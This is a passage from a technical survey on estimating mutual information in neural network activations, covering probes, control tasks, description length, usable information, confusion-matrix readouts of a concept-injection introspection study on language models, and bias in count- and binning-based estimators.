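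Choi and colleagues also prove that, for two equally likely classes that a linear probe can separate perfectly with a margin *d*, the estimate falls short of the true mutual information by less than e^(−d) nats. For a probe trained on cross-entropy, this holds because the log-odds of the right class are at least *d* for every example, so the cross-entropy is at most ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is smaller than e^(−d). A margin of 3 leaves an error of less than 0.05 nats out of the 0.69 available. They propose the margin as a measure of how good a representation is. This measure needs a limit on the probe's weights, because doubling the weights doubles the margin without changing the representation.

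### Why estimates can rise with depth

The data processing inequality means that a whole layer can't contain more information about Z than the layer before it. Yet probe scores often increase over the first layers of a network. Choi and colleagues studied this in XLS-R, a speech model with 24 transformer layers and 300 million parameters. They cut single words and phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) from a dataset of 116.5 hours of speech in six languages. They ran each clip through the model, averaged each layer's activations over time, and used probes to identify which of 76 words or 99 phonemes the clip contained.

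For words, the linear probe's estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. Choi and colleagues explain that the information becomes easier for a linear probe to read and does not increase. For example, take the activation from the first section that is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other. The best linear probe scores 0 bits on it, because no single threshold separates 0 from both +1 and −1. If the next layer squares the activation, a linear probe on that layer scores 1 bit. The true information is 1 bit in both layers, and only the divergence term has shrunk.

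If this explanation is right, a more powerful probe should give higher estimates and a flatter curve. Choi and colleagues tested two such probes. The first was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. For the second, they fine-tuned all the XLS-R layers after the one under study, in effect using them as a very large probe. At the layers where they compared all three probes, fine-tuning gave the highest estimates, followed by the small network and then the linear probe. The fine-tuned estimates show that the later layers keep word information that a linear probe misses. In some early layers, fine-tuning had slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe but a higher information estimate, so the two measures can rank probes differently.

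Task difficulty also mattered. The linear probe's curve for phonemes never turned downwards. When Choi and colleagues raised the minimum number of examples per word, which left fewer, more common words, the hump in the word curve gradually disappeared. This change greatly altered H(Z), but the estimate divided by H(Z) stayed roughly the same.

Some of the rise could be a real increase in the information that the time-averaged activations contain, because the average of one layer's activations over time is not a function of the average of the layer below.

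A rising score at a single position can also reflect a real increase in information, as in the networks that build task vectors. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) replaced the verb of a sentence with a mask symbol and used linear probes to test whether BERT's vector at that position showed if the verb was singular or plural. Before the first layer, the vector is the same for every masked verb, so the score is 0 for any probe. The score then rose steadily as the network moved information to that position from other words, and by the middle layers the probe could remove nearly all the uncertainty. Interpreting a rising curve therefore requires knowing which activations the probe received and whether a stronger probe gives the same curve.

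### How powerful should the probe be?

The estimate is a lower bound, so a better probe can only bring it closer to the truth. However, Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already asked, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, whether a probe's success shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. A probe for parts of speech could recognize each word from its vector and look up the tag that the word had in the training set. Testing on held-out data does not prevent this, because most words in the test set also occur in the training set.

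To measure the effect, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing the tag of each word. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". They tested the idea on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech:

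| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the control. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help. Selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers in the opposite order from accuracy. Linear probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may be more accurate only because word identity is easier to read there.

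Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a probe can predict a word's part of speech from its vector, then the vector contains that information, whether the probe uses a grammatical regularity or a lookup table. They therefore reject the distinction between the vector encoding the part of speech and the probe learning it, and conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. They also object that control tasks penalize memorization, because learning a language requires a lot of it.

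They point out an awkward consequence of their position. If BERT never gives two different sentences identical vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a property of the language rather than of BERT. Likewise, a powerful enough probe with access to every position in the first layer could count the Markov chains' transitions itself, and its score would approach I(Z;X) even if the network had learned nothing about the chains.

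Pimentel and colleagues compared each representation with a simplified version of itself instead of using a control task. They replaced BERT's vector for each word with one from fastText, which is the same wherever the word appears, and called the difference in information the gain from context. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because the word can be recovered from BERT's vector, but the estimate for parts of speech was negative in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, probes on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and probes on fastText only 0.23. The probes on BERT's vectors must have been further from the optimum. Comparisons of fractions between layers or networks can be wrong for the same reason, since each score is a lower bound and the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

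Later work kept controls but weakened the case for treating selectivity as decisive. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random, and recommends using either one rather than cross-entropy alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

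Controls remain useful when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state into a language model will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, which shows that they detect more than position.

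### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, address the same problem by measuring the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, expressed as a description length in bits. They agree that a large probe may reach high accuracy on random labels, but point out that this takes more effort than it does on real labels.

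They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels and she must send them to Bob. Without learning, each label costs log2 K bits. A trained probe makes the labels cheaper to send, since a label with probability q costs −log2 q bits, but Bob does not have the probe. In the "online" version of the code, Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

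$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i(\text{block } i+1 \mid \text{its activations})$$

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, S is the number of blocks and q_i is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and the total sent roughly doubled at each step. If the classes are easy to learn from the activations, the probe becomes accurate early and most labels are cheap.

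They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but sending the labels took 96 kilobits (about 0.10 bits per label) for the real task and 515 kilobits (about 0.56 bits per label) for the control. A second code, in which Alice sends a compressed form of the probe's weights, gave similar totals of 85 and 470 kilobits. Description length was also more stable than accuracy when they changed the size of the probe.

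The expected code length per label is at least H(Z|R), so H(Z) minus that length is another lower bound on the mutual information. This bound is usually lower than the ordinary probe estimate because the early labels take more bits to encode. As the dataset grows, these extra bits are spread over more labels, so description lengths are comparable only for datasets of the same size.

Pimentel and Cotterell include the amount of data in the measure, plotting the information a learner can extract after seeing N examples. With unlimited data, the curve converges to the mutual information if the learner's model can represent the true distribution. With very little data, the learner can overfit BERT's vectors and predict less well than it would from class frequencies alone. In this framework, processing can increase the information a learner can extract, which fits the experience of people who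 train classifiers on pretrained networks.

### Usable information

Another response is to make the limits of the probe part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues do so in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). One of their motivating examples is an encrypted message. It may have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but an opponent who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from it. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define usable information, or V-information, as the reduction in the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

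$$I_V(R \to Z) = \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z)] - \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z|R)]$$

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the activation that takes the values 0, +1 and −1 has 0 bits of usable information and its square has 1 bit. This increase looked like an artefact of the probe when the goal was to estimate mutual information, but it is a correct measurement of usable information. The notation has an arrow because usable information, unlike mutual information, is not symmetric.

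A trained probe may fall short of the best predictor in its family V because its training data is finite. If V includes predictors that ignore R and output the class frequencies, the probe's expected score on held-out data is at most the usable information I_V, which is at most I(Z;R). A linear probe's expected score is therefore a lower bound on both, and it is usually much closer to I_V.

The framework also assigns a value to individual examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which compares the log-probability of the true class with and without the input. The value is negative when an example's activations lower the predicted probability of the true class, although the average over all examples cannot be negative.

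Lasri and colleagues divide usable information by the first term of its definition, the uncertainty about Z for a predictor that does not see R. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and is the usable-information counterpart of the uncertainty coefficient I(Z;R)/H(Z). They call it "V-uncertainty", a confusing name because a value of 1 means no uncertainty remains. For K equally likely classes, the divisor is log K, so the ratio is the fraction of capacity available to a restricted predictor. In their experiment, it was near its maximum in every layer for visible nouns and verbs. They stress that a probe may find information the network never uses, and that only an intervention on the activations can show that the network uses it.

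Much of the dispute about the size of probes disappears once each quantity is matched to its question:

| Quantity | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Mutual information | How much could an observer with unlimited computing power learn about Z from R? |
| Held-out probe estimate | How much did this probe recover after training on this dataset? |
| Selectivity | How much more accurate is the probe on real labels than on random labels it can memorize? |
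| Description length | How many bits does it take to send the labels, including the cost of learning to predict them? |
| Usable information | How much could the best probe of a given kind recover? |
| Normalized usable information | What share of the uncertainty about Z could that probe remove? |

Pimentel and colleagues are right about estimating I(Z;R), which calls for the strongest well-calibrated probe available. But I(Z;R) is often the wrong quantity for studying how a network organizes its knowledge, as their own argument about BERT shows. A fixed family of simple probes is better for that purpose, provided that researchers name the family and do not present the score as the total information.

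### One probe for several models

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single probe to compare latent chain-of-thought models. These models work through a problem in a series of hidden vectors instead of written steps, so it is hard to tell whether the vectors contain any reasoning. The paper measures how much information the vectors carry about the steps of a correct written solution. Z is therefore a short text, such as the calculation 600 × 30/100 = 180, rather than one of K classes.

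They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. Some learned only from the final answers. Others also learned from written solutions, and training gradually replaced the steps of these solutions with hidden vectors. Some versions in each group had an extra objective. "Reconstruction" trained a decoder to recover the text of a step from its vector, and "compression" moved the vector closer to the average of the step's word embeddings.

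Chen and colleagues then froze the models, collected a 768-dimensional vector for each step, and pooled the vectors from all models into one dataset. The probe passes a vector through a linear layer to a copy of GPT-2, which predicts the text of the step one token at a time. Its loss is the average cross-entropy per token. All the models are tested on the same solutions, so H(Z) is the same for each, and a lower loss raises the lower bound on the information. Sharing one probe also makes the comparison fairer, since separate probes might differ by chance in how well they train.

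To check that the ranking did not depend on GPT-2, they trained two smaller probes on the same vectors:

| Training of the model | Accuracy on problems | Loss, two-layer perceptron | Loss, small transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written steps, reconstruction | 35–39% | 1.310 | 0.375 |
| Written steps | 31% | 1.755 | 0.722 |
| Final answers, reconstruction | 18% | 1.806 | 0.775 |
| Final answers | 18% | 1.861 | 0.824 |
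| Final answers, compression | 13% | 2.145 | 1.049 |
| Written steps, compression | 23% | 2.194 | 1.097 |

All three probes ranked the models in the same order, but the losses depend heavily on the probe. For the best model, the perceptron's loss is more than three times the transformer's. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as potentially conservative lower bounds.

They also conclude that the information in the vectors strictly limits reasoning accuracy. The top rows of the table fit this claim, but the last row does not. The model trained on written steps with compression has the highest loss under both probes, yet it solves more problems than any model trained only on final answers. Its vectors may hold useful information that these probes cannot extract, or information that helps with the answer without matching the written steps.

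Converting these losses to fractions would require one more measurement, the loss of the same kind of decoder trained without any vector. A decoder can predict part of a calculation from the tokens before it, and this baseline would show how much. The reduction in loss due to the vector, divided by the baseline, would be the normalized usable information of Lasri and colleagues.

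## Reading the fraction from a confusion matrix: nine concepts injected into a language model

A probe has to be trained, so some of its score may come from the probe itself rather than the representation. If the network can answer a multiple-choice question about Z, a researcher can skip the probe and collect the network's own answers in a confusion matrix. Each row is a true value of Z and each column is an answer. Dividing every count by the total gives the joint distribution of Z and the answer, Ẑ. The mutual information I(Z;Ẑ) uses the same formula as I(Z;R), with Ẑ in place of R.

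If the answer depends on Z only through R, this is at most I(Z;R), by the data processing inequality. Neuroscientists have long used the method to estimate how much information nerve cells carry about a stimulus. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, which applies it to the nerve fibres that carry touch, explains that the bound is tight when the activity can be sorted into as many categories as there are stimuli with little loss of information. It also divides the result by the log of the number of stimuli, which gives the fraction used here.

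### Hard predictions and averaged probabilities

Many readouts produce a probability for each class. We can turn these into a confusion matrix either by counting only the most likely class on each trial (a hard prediction) or by averaging the probabilities over all trials with the same true class. *A subjective distance between stimuli* describes both methods and notes that each loses information. In the long run, averaging gives the same matrix as sampling an answer from the probabilities on each trial. The sampled answer still depends on Z only through R, so I(Z;R) is an upper limit for both methods.

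They can give very different results. Suppose Z is A or B with equal probability, and the network's probabilities are the same every time a class occurs:

| Probability of A when Z = A | Probability of A when Z = B | Hard predictions | Averaged probabilities | Cross-entropy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.03 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.26 bits |

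In both cases I(Z;R) is 1 bit, because the probabilities identify the class. In the first row the hard predictions are always right, but averaging treats the network as if it were wrong 40% of the time. In the second row the hard prediction is always A, which gives no information about the class, while averaging keeps a little of the difference between the two classes' probabilities.

### The experiment

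In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used averaged probabilities to test whether a language model's activations reveal a concept planted earlier in the conversation. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers and public weights. Z was one of nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming or music. For each concept they computed a steering vector, a direction in activation space that separates prompts about the concept from neutral prompts. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes makes it write about the concept.

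In the experiment the model never wrote anything with the vector switched on. The procedure was:

1. Add the vector to the activations in layers 21 to 42 while the model processes an opening message and a fixed reply.
2. Remove the vector. The model keeps a cache of keys and values, the vectors that later positions read through attention, and these still bear the effects of the injection.
3. Ask which concept, if any, the researchers injected. The question includes a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order, plus "no injection".
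4. Read the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next.

The text is the same whichever concept the researchers inject, so it provides 0 bits about Z. The ceiling I(Z;X) from the earlier sections does not apply, because Z enters through the injected vector rather than the input.

They used the logit lens to read the digits at layers before the last. A transformer ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer's activations and converts the scores into probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. It has no parameters to train, so unlike a probe it can't memorize labels. But an earlier layer may store information in a form that the final matrix can't read, so a low score at that layer may only mean that the lens can't read the information there.

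Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the question with five orderings of the list and ten versions of each steering vector. They averaged the probabilities, dropped the "no injection" column, rescaled each row to sum to 1, and computed the mutual information for nine equally likely concepts. The maximum possible mutual information is log2 9, or 3.17 bits.

The matrix at layer 62 gave 1.05 bits of mutual information when the prompt accurately described the injection and came with a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations. This is 33.1% of the maximum, a ratio called "channel efficiency". That much information leaves a little over four effective candidates out of nine. Without the document, the figure was 0.61 bits, or 19%.

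The 24 prompts combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background document. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits (52%). It asked in poetic language whether a concept was "echoing" and included a text on the history of introspection in human psychology. The document that helped most with the accurate description gave the lowest figure with the poetic description, 1.21 bits.

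Although the injection ends at layer 42, the yes-or-no signal that something was injected appears only around layer 48. Information about which concept was injected follows a similar path, peaking at layers 61 and 62 and then dropping in the last two layers. The model switching to "no injection" can't explain the drop, because the calculation leaves that option out. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have taught the model to deny such abilities, or that denials are more likely in ordinary text, but they tested neither idea.

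Two larger models, each with 80 layers, gave lower figures. Qwen2.5-72B reached 1.19 bits (38%) and Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.92 bits (29%), both at layer 78. Each figure is also the best of 24 prompts, so the fair comparison is with 1.66 bits, not 1.05.

### What a single number hides

The table gives the results for each concept that were used to calculate the figure of 1.05 bits. The last column can be calculated from the other two when all nine concepts are equally common.

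| Concept | Answer is correct when this concept is injected | Share of all answers | This answer is correct when it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% | 38% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 23% |
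| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |

The model almost always answers "programming" when programming is injected, but that is also its most common answer when another concept is injected. Seeing that answer should therefore raise the probability of programming only from 11% to 26%. "Love" is a much rarer and more reliable answer. The model fails completely on bread, answering "bread" no more often after an injection of bread than after any other.

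"Programming" and "truth" make up three quarters of all answers, so the answers have an entropy of only about 2.06 bits. Because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, no readout with these answer frequencies could get above 65% of log K.

The average accuracy over the nine concepts is 30%, whereas a readout with evenly spread errors would need about 61% to provide 1.05 bits.

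The pattern also depends on the prompt. With the poetic prompt that gave 1.66 bits, the readout identified death 89% of the time, up from 6%, but it still failed completely on cats and bread.

### Renormalizing and choosing the best prompt

Dropping the "no injection" answer makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the activations distinguish the concepts, since a model's tendency to deny injections would otherwise hide the distinction. But rescaling the averaged rows can raise the result above I(Z;R), so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

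Suppose there are two equally likely concepts. On one trial in ten, the activations reveal the concept and the network names it. On the other nine, they hold no trace of it and the network answers "no injection". I(Z;R) is 0.1 bits, and so is the figure from the full matrix. Dropping the "no injection" column and rescaling the rows leaves only correct answers, so the matrix then gives 1 bit. The rescaled figure measures only how informative the answers are when the network names a concept. Rescaling each trial's probabilities before averaging would restore the guarantee that the figure can't exceed I(Z;R), because those probabilities are still a function of R. Reporting the ten-column figure as well would show how much dropping the column changes the result.

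Taking the best of 24 prompts raises the figure too. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues described an earlier version of the study in *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, where the best of 16 prompts gave 1.36 bits (43%). The later version used the same model but added two background documents, one of which raised the best result to 1.66 bits. The lowest of the 24 prompts gave 0.52 bits, so "up to 52%" is the top of a range that starts at 16%.

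The maximum still shows how much this readout can recover with a good prompt. It is a poor guide to what a typical prompt recovers, or to how well the best prompt would work with other concepts, because vgel and colleagues chose and scored that prompt on the same nine concepts. They had also picked these nine from a longer list, partly by how well the model detected them. But they did not tune the list for telling concepts apart, so they regard their figures as lower bounds on what is achievable. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a similar experiment on models that process images and text, is better designed in this respect because it generally selects its settings on 50 concepts and tests them on another 150.

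### Does the model recognize the concept?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of introspection, which they define narrowly as an accurate report on an internal state that is caused by that state and unavailable to outsiders. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, object that the readout shows only that the effects of the injection persist. The injected "bread" may remain in the cache and raise the probability of bread-related answers without any process in the model recognizing it as an injected thought.

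Their experiments make this plausible. They injected 821 concepts into two larger models and asked an open question without a list of concepts to choose from. The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. In Qwen3-235B, 75% of the wrong names were "apple". When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, reports of an injection hardly changed, but for injections at middle and later layers, the model mentioned the correct concept far less often. They conclude that the models detect something unusual but don't identify it, and that the correct names come from continued steering.

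Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that their design rules out the simplest form of this explanation. The steering stops before the question appears, and the answer is a digit whose meaning changes each time the list is shuffled, so a tendency to write "bread" would not produce the right digit. They accept that the design does not rule out persistence. They claim only that later processing uses the injected representation to answer, not that the model monitors its own states.

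The reply is sound, but it doesn't answer Lederman and Mahowald's main point. If the attention mechanism favours the list item that best matches what remains in the cache, it will find the right digit without real recognition. The information about the concept is highest with prompts where the model's yes-or-no answers are at chance, which favours this reading. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection did tend to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), but neither larger model showed a significant correlation.

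Both explanations predict the same matrix, so mutual information can't distinguish them, but a control could. *Did I See It or Think It?* compares a question about injected thoughts with a prompt that applies the same steering without asking about them. In its main comparison, the model named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts and in 3.3% under steering alone. But among the models that followed the steering-only prompt, only Gemma-3-27B showed any such gain. An equivalent control for the nine-concept list would apply the same steering and ask the model to pick any item. If the digit carried just as many bits about the injected concept, the question about injection would add no information.

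*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested a related distinction, between concepts injected into a model's activations and concepts suggested by the text. In trials where the text pushed the model towards a concept without an injection, four open-weight models often reported an injection, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models detect anomalies in general. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that text also changes a model's activations, so the models may have access to the state but be confused about its source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not run this test on their own signal.

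### Why counts overestimate information

Another problem with a matrix of counts is that random answers look informative when there are few of them. If a network answers by tossing a fair coin on two trials for each of two concepts, its answers sometimes separate the two concepts perfectly, which gives a plug-in estimate of 1 bit. More often, one concept gets two identical answers and the other gets one of each, which gives 0.31 bits. The average over all outcomes is 0.28 bits, although the true information is zero. The formula never gives a negative estimate, so nothing offsets the positive ones.

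The general formula comes from the bias of entropy estimates. A small sample looks less varied than its source, so a plug-in entropy over m possible outcomes is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where N is the number of trials. Mutual information equals H(Z) + H(Ẑ) − H(Z,Ẑ). The first two entropies have K outcomes each and the joint entropy has K², so its larger error dominates and the estimate comes out too high. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves the result for tables of any size. For a K-by-K table of independent variables, in bits, it is

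$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(K-1)^2}{2N \ln 2}$$

With nine concepts and 90 trials, this bias is 0.51 bits, or 16% of log K, even if the answers contain no information about the concept. With 900 trials it is 0.05 bits. The formula assumes that every cell of the table can occur, so it doesn't apply to a perfect readout, which uses only nine cells. In that case, with equal numbers of trials per concept, the plug-in estimate is exactly log K and has no bias.

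Reducing R to one of K answers helps keep the bias manageable. *Information loss in an optimal maximum likelihood decoding* notes that decoded information, like information calculated from the full responses, is typically an overestimate, but that its bias is no larger when there are far fewer classes than possible responses.

Researchers correct the bias in several ways:

- **Subtract the formula.** This is the Miller–Madow correction, and it works when there are many trials per cell.
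- **Count only the answers that can occur.** The Panzeri–Treves correction replaces K with the number of relevant answers for each true class. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that simply counting the answers seen so far gives too low a number, and that a Bayesian procedure improves it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies the correction to language models.
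- **Extrapolate.** *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* recomputes the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, plots it against 1/N, and extends the line to 1/N = 0, which stands for unlimited data.
- **Shuffle.** *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals* subtracts the average estimate from five random reassignments of the labels. According to *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, this slightly underestimates the information when the true value is high.

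None of these corrections can fix the estimate from a table with too few trials. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several corrections on tables of network activation patterns against class labels. When there were few distinct patterns relative to the number of samples, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits. When there were many, it averaged 3.739 bits, and some corrected values were negative, as low as −3.169 bits. Those values are obviously wrong, since mutual information can't be negative, but the other corrections produced wrong values that looked reasonable. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds didn't reveal the problem either, because the plug-in estimates varied least where their bias was greatest.

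### Why averaged probabilities are different

The bias formula applies to counts, but the injection experiment averages probabilities. If the network gives the same probabilities on every trial with a given concept, one trial determines that row of the matrix exactly, and there is no sampling bias at any N. If it puts all its probability on one answer in each trial, but that answer varies between trials, averaging is the same as counting and the full bias applies. Real networks fall between these extremes, and to a first approximation their bias is proportional to the variance of the probabilities between trials, which can't exceed the variance of single answers drawn from them.

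The averaged matrix does not show where a network lies on this scale. The 39% for love could mean a probability of 0.39 on every trial or near-certainty on 39% of trials. This matters most for the weakest prompts. Nine concepts with ten steering vectors each make 90 trials, and if each trial had produced a hard answer, chance alone would account for the lowest figure among the 24 prompts, 0.52 bits. The five orderings of the list raise the total to 450 trials. If all 450 go into one matrix and count as independent, the bias from chance is at most about 0.10 bits, a tenth of the 1.05 bits and a fifth of the 0.52. The calculation that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe does not correct for this bias.

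## Estimating the information from the distribution of activations

Another way to estimate I(Z;R) is to skip the guesses about Z and work out how the activations themselves are distributed. The starting point is again a set of activation vectors with known classes. Mutual information is the average, over these pairs of r and z, of

$$\log \frac{p(r|z)}{p(r)}$$

The numerator is the density of class z's vectors around r, and the denominator is the density of all vectors there. If a vector comes from chain 5, and chain 5's vectors are eight times as dense around it as vectors in general, it contributes log2 8 = 3 bits to the average.

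We don't know these densities for a real network. The methods below differ in how they estimate them, or their ratio, from a finite sample. The earlier example of one activation and two classes, with means −1 and +1 and variance 1, is a convenient test because we know its mutual information is 0.49 bits.

### Binning

The simplest method divides the range of an activation into bins and counts how often each class falls in each bin. These counts form a table like a confusion matrix, with bins in place of predicted classes, and the plug-in formula estimates the mutual information in bits from them.

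A bin number is a function of R, so with unlimited data binning can only lose information. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, note that the binned value then approaches the true value as the binning improves. With a finite sample, however, very narrow bins give badly wrong estimates. The last column below gives the approximate average estimate from 1,000 samples of the two-class example, half from each class.

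| Bins | Unlimited data | 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two, split at zero | 0.37 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Width 1 | 0.46 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Width 0.1 | 0.49 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Width 0.001 | 0.49 bits | 0.95 bits |

With bins 0.001 wide, most samples are alone in their bin. A bin with one sample contains one class, so the bin number seems to identify the class. As the bins get narrower, the estimate reaches H(Z), even if the activations are pure noise. If the classes are equally likely, the fraction is then 1. When both variables are continuous and the bins for both keep getting narrower, the estimate reaches log N for N samples, as *Learning clinical networks from medical records based on information estimates* explains.

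The two errors cancel at some bin width between wide and narrow, but that width is hard to find. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested binning on two kinds of artificial data with 10,000 points each and the same class frequencies. The best bins held about 100 points for one and about 600 for the other. Only the shapes of the distributions differed, and a researcher with real data does not know the shape. Paninski (2003) proved that a misapplied counting estimate can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data, and warned that standard confidence intervals greatly understate its error.

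The tanh function keeps a neural network's activations between −1 and 1, and an influential 2017 study of tanh networks divided that range into 30 equal bins. Some other common activation functions have no upper limit, so there is no fixed range to divide. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) points out that these activations can be binned in many ways and that the choice can significantly change the estimate. The choice of bins became part of a long dispute about what happens to information during training, which a later section covers.

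Whole vectors are harder still, because with 64 activations and only two bins for each, there are 2^64 cells (about 18 billion billion), so nearly every vector has a cell to itself. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, avoid this by binning one dimension at a time. They divide each dimension into equal-width bins between its smallest and largest observed values, estimate its entropy with a Miller–Madow correction, and average over dimensions. To measure how regularly the network represents a label, they subtract the average for vectors with that label from the average for all vectors.

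The averaging makes the measure fast and stable, but the measure no longer estimates I(Z;R). Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, with the same sign in class A and opposite signs in class B. Each activation alone carries 0 bits about the class, but together they carry 1 bit. Conklin and Smith acknowledge that their measure is limited in tracking dependence between dimensions.

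In Conklin and Smith's 128-dimensional model, the normalized score for the identity of a word in one dataset was 0.053. A small amount of information in each of 128 dimensions could be enough to identify the word, so this score does not mean that the vectors contain 5% of the information about it. It is safer to use the scores as Conklin and Smith do, to compare stages of training and sizes of model.

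### One Gaussian per class

If the vectors of each class form a single cloud, a few numbers describe the cloud and no bins are necessary. The input is the labelled vectors, and the procedure is:

1. For each class z, compute the mean vector and the covariance matrix Σ_z. Together they define a Gaussian distribution.
2. Compute the entropy of each Gaussian and average over the classes, weighted by their frequencies. In d dimensions this gives

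$$H(R|Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\big[(2\pi e)^d\,|\Sigma_z|\big]$$

3. Combine the Gaussians into a mixture, with density p(r) = Σ p(z) p(r|z). Its entropy has no exact formula, so draw many random vectors from it and average −log2 p(r). This estimates H(R).
4. Subtract H(R|Z) from H(R).

In the two-class example, H(R) is 2.53 bits and H(R|Z) is 2.05 bits. Their difference before rounding is 0.49 bits, which is the correct value. The determinant |Σ_z| measures the volume of the cloud of vectors in class z. If the clouds are small compared with the region they cover together, we can learn a lot about a vector's class by seeing the vector. Gibson and colleagues use a mixture estimate for their task vectors, and a later section shows how that estimate changes over training.

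The output equals the information of the fitted mixture, apart from sampling error in step 3. If the real classes aren't Gaussian, the estimate can be too high or too low.

The Gaussian estimate is too low when the classes differ mainly in the shape of their distributions. Suppose class A's activations fall in two tight clumps at −1 and +1, and class B's follow a standard normal distribution. Both classes have mean 0 and variance close to 1, so the two fitted Gaussians are nearly identical and the estimate is about 0. The true information is close to 1 bit, because B's activations rarely fall in the clumps.

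Outliers can cause the opposite error. Suppose both classes follow a standard normal distribution, except that 1% of class B's activations come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 100. The true information is about 0.005 bits, since only the rare outliers distinguish the classes. But the Gaussian fitted to B has a standard deviation of about 10, ten times that of A, and the information computed from the two fitted Gaussians is about 0.63 bits.

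Checking the Gaussian assumption takes little extra computation. By Bayes' rule, the fitted Gaussians give a probability for each class at any r, so they can act as a probe. Scoring those probabilities on real held-out vectors, instead of vectors drawn from the mixture, again gives the lower bound described in the section on probes. In the outlier example, the held-out estimate is about −0.6 bits, which shows that the fit is bad. If the held-out estimate agrees with the one from the mixture, the Gaussian assumption probably introduces little error.

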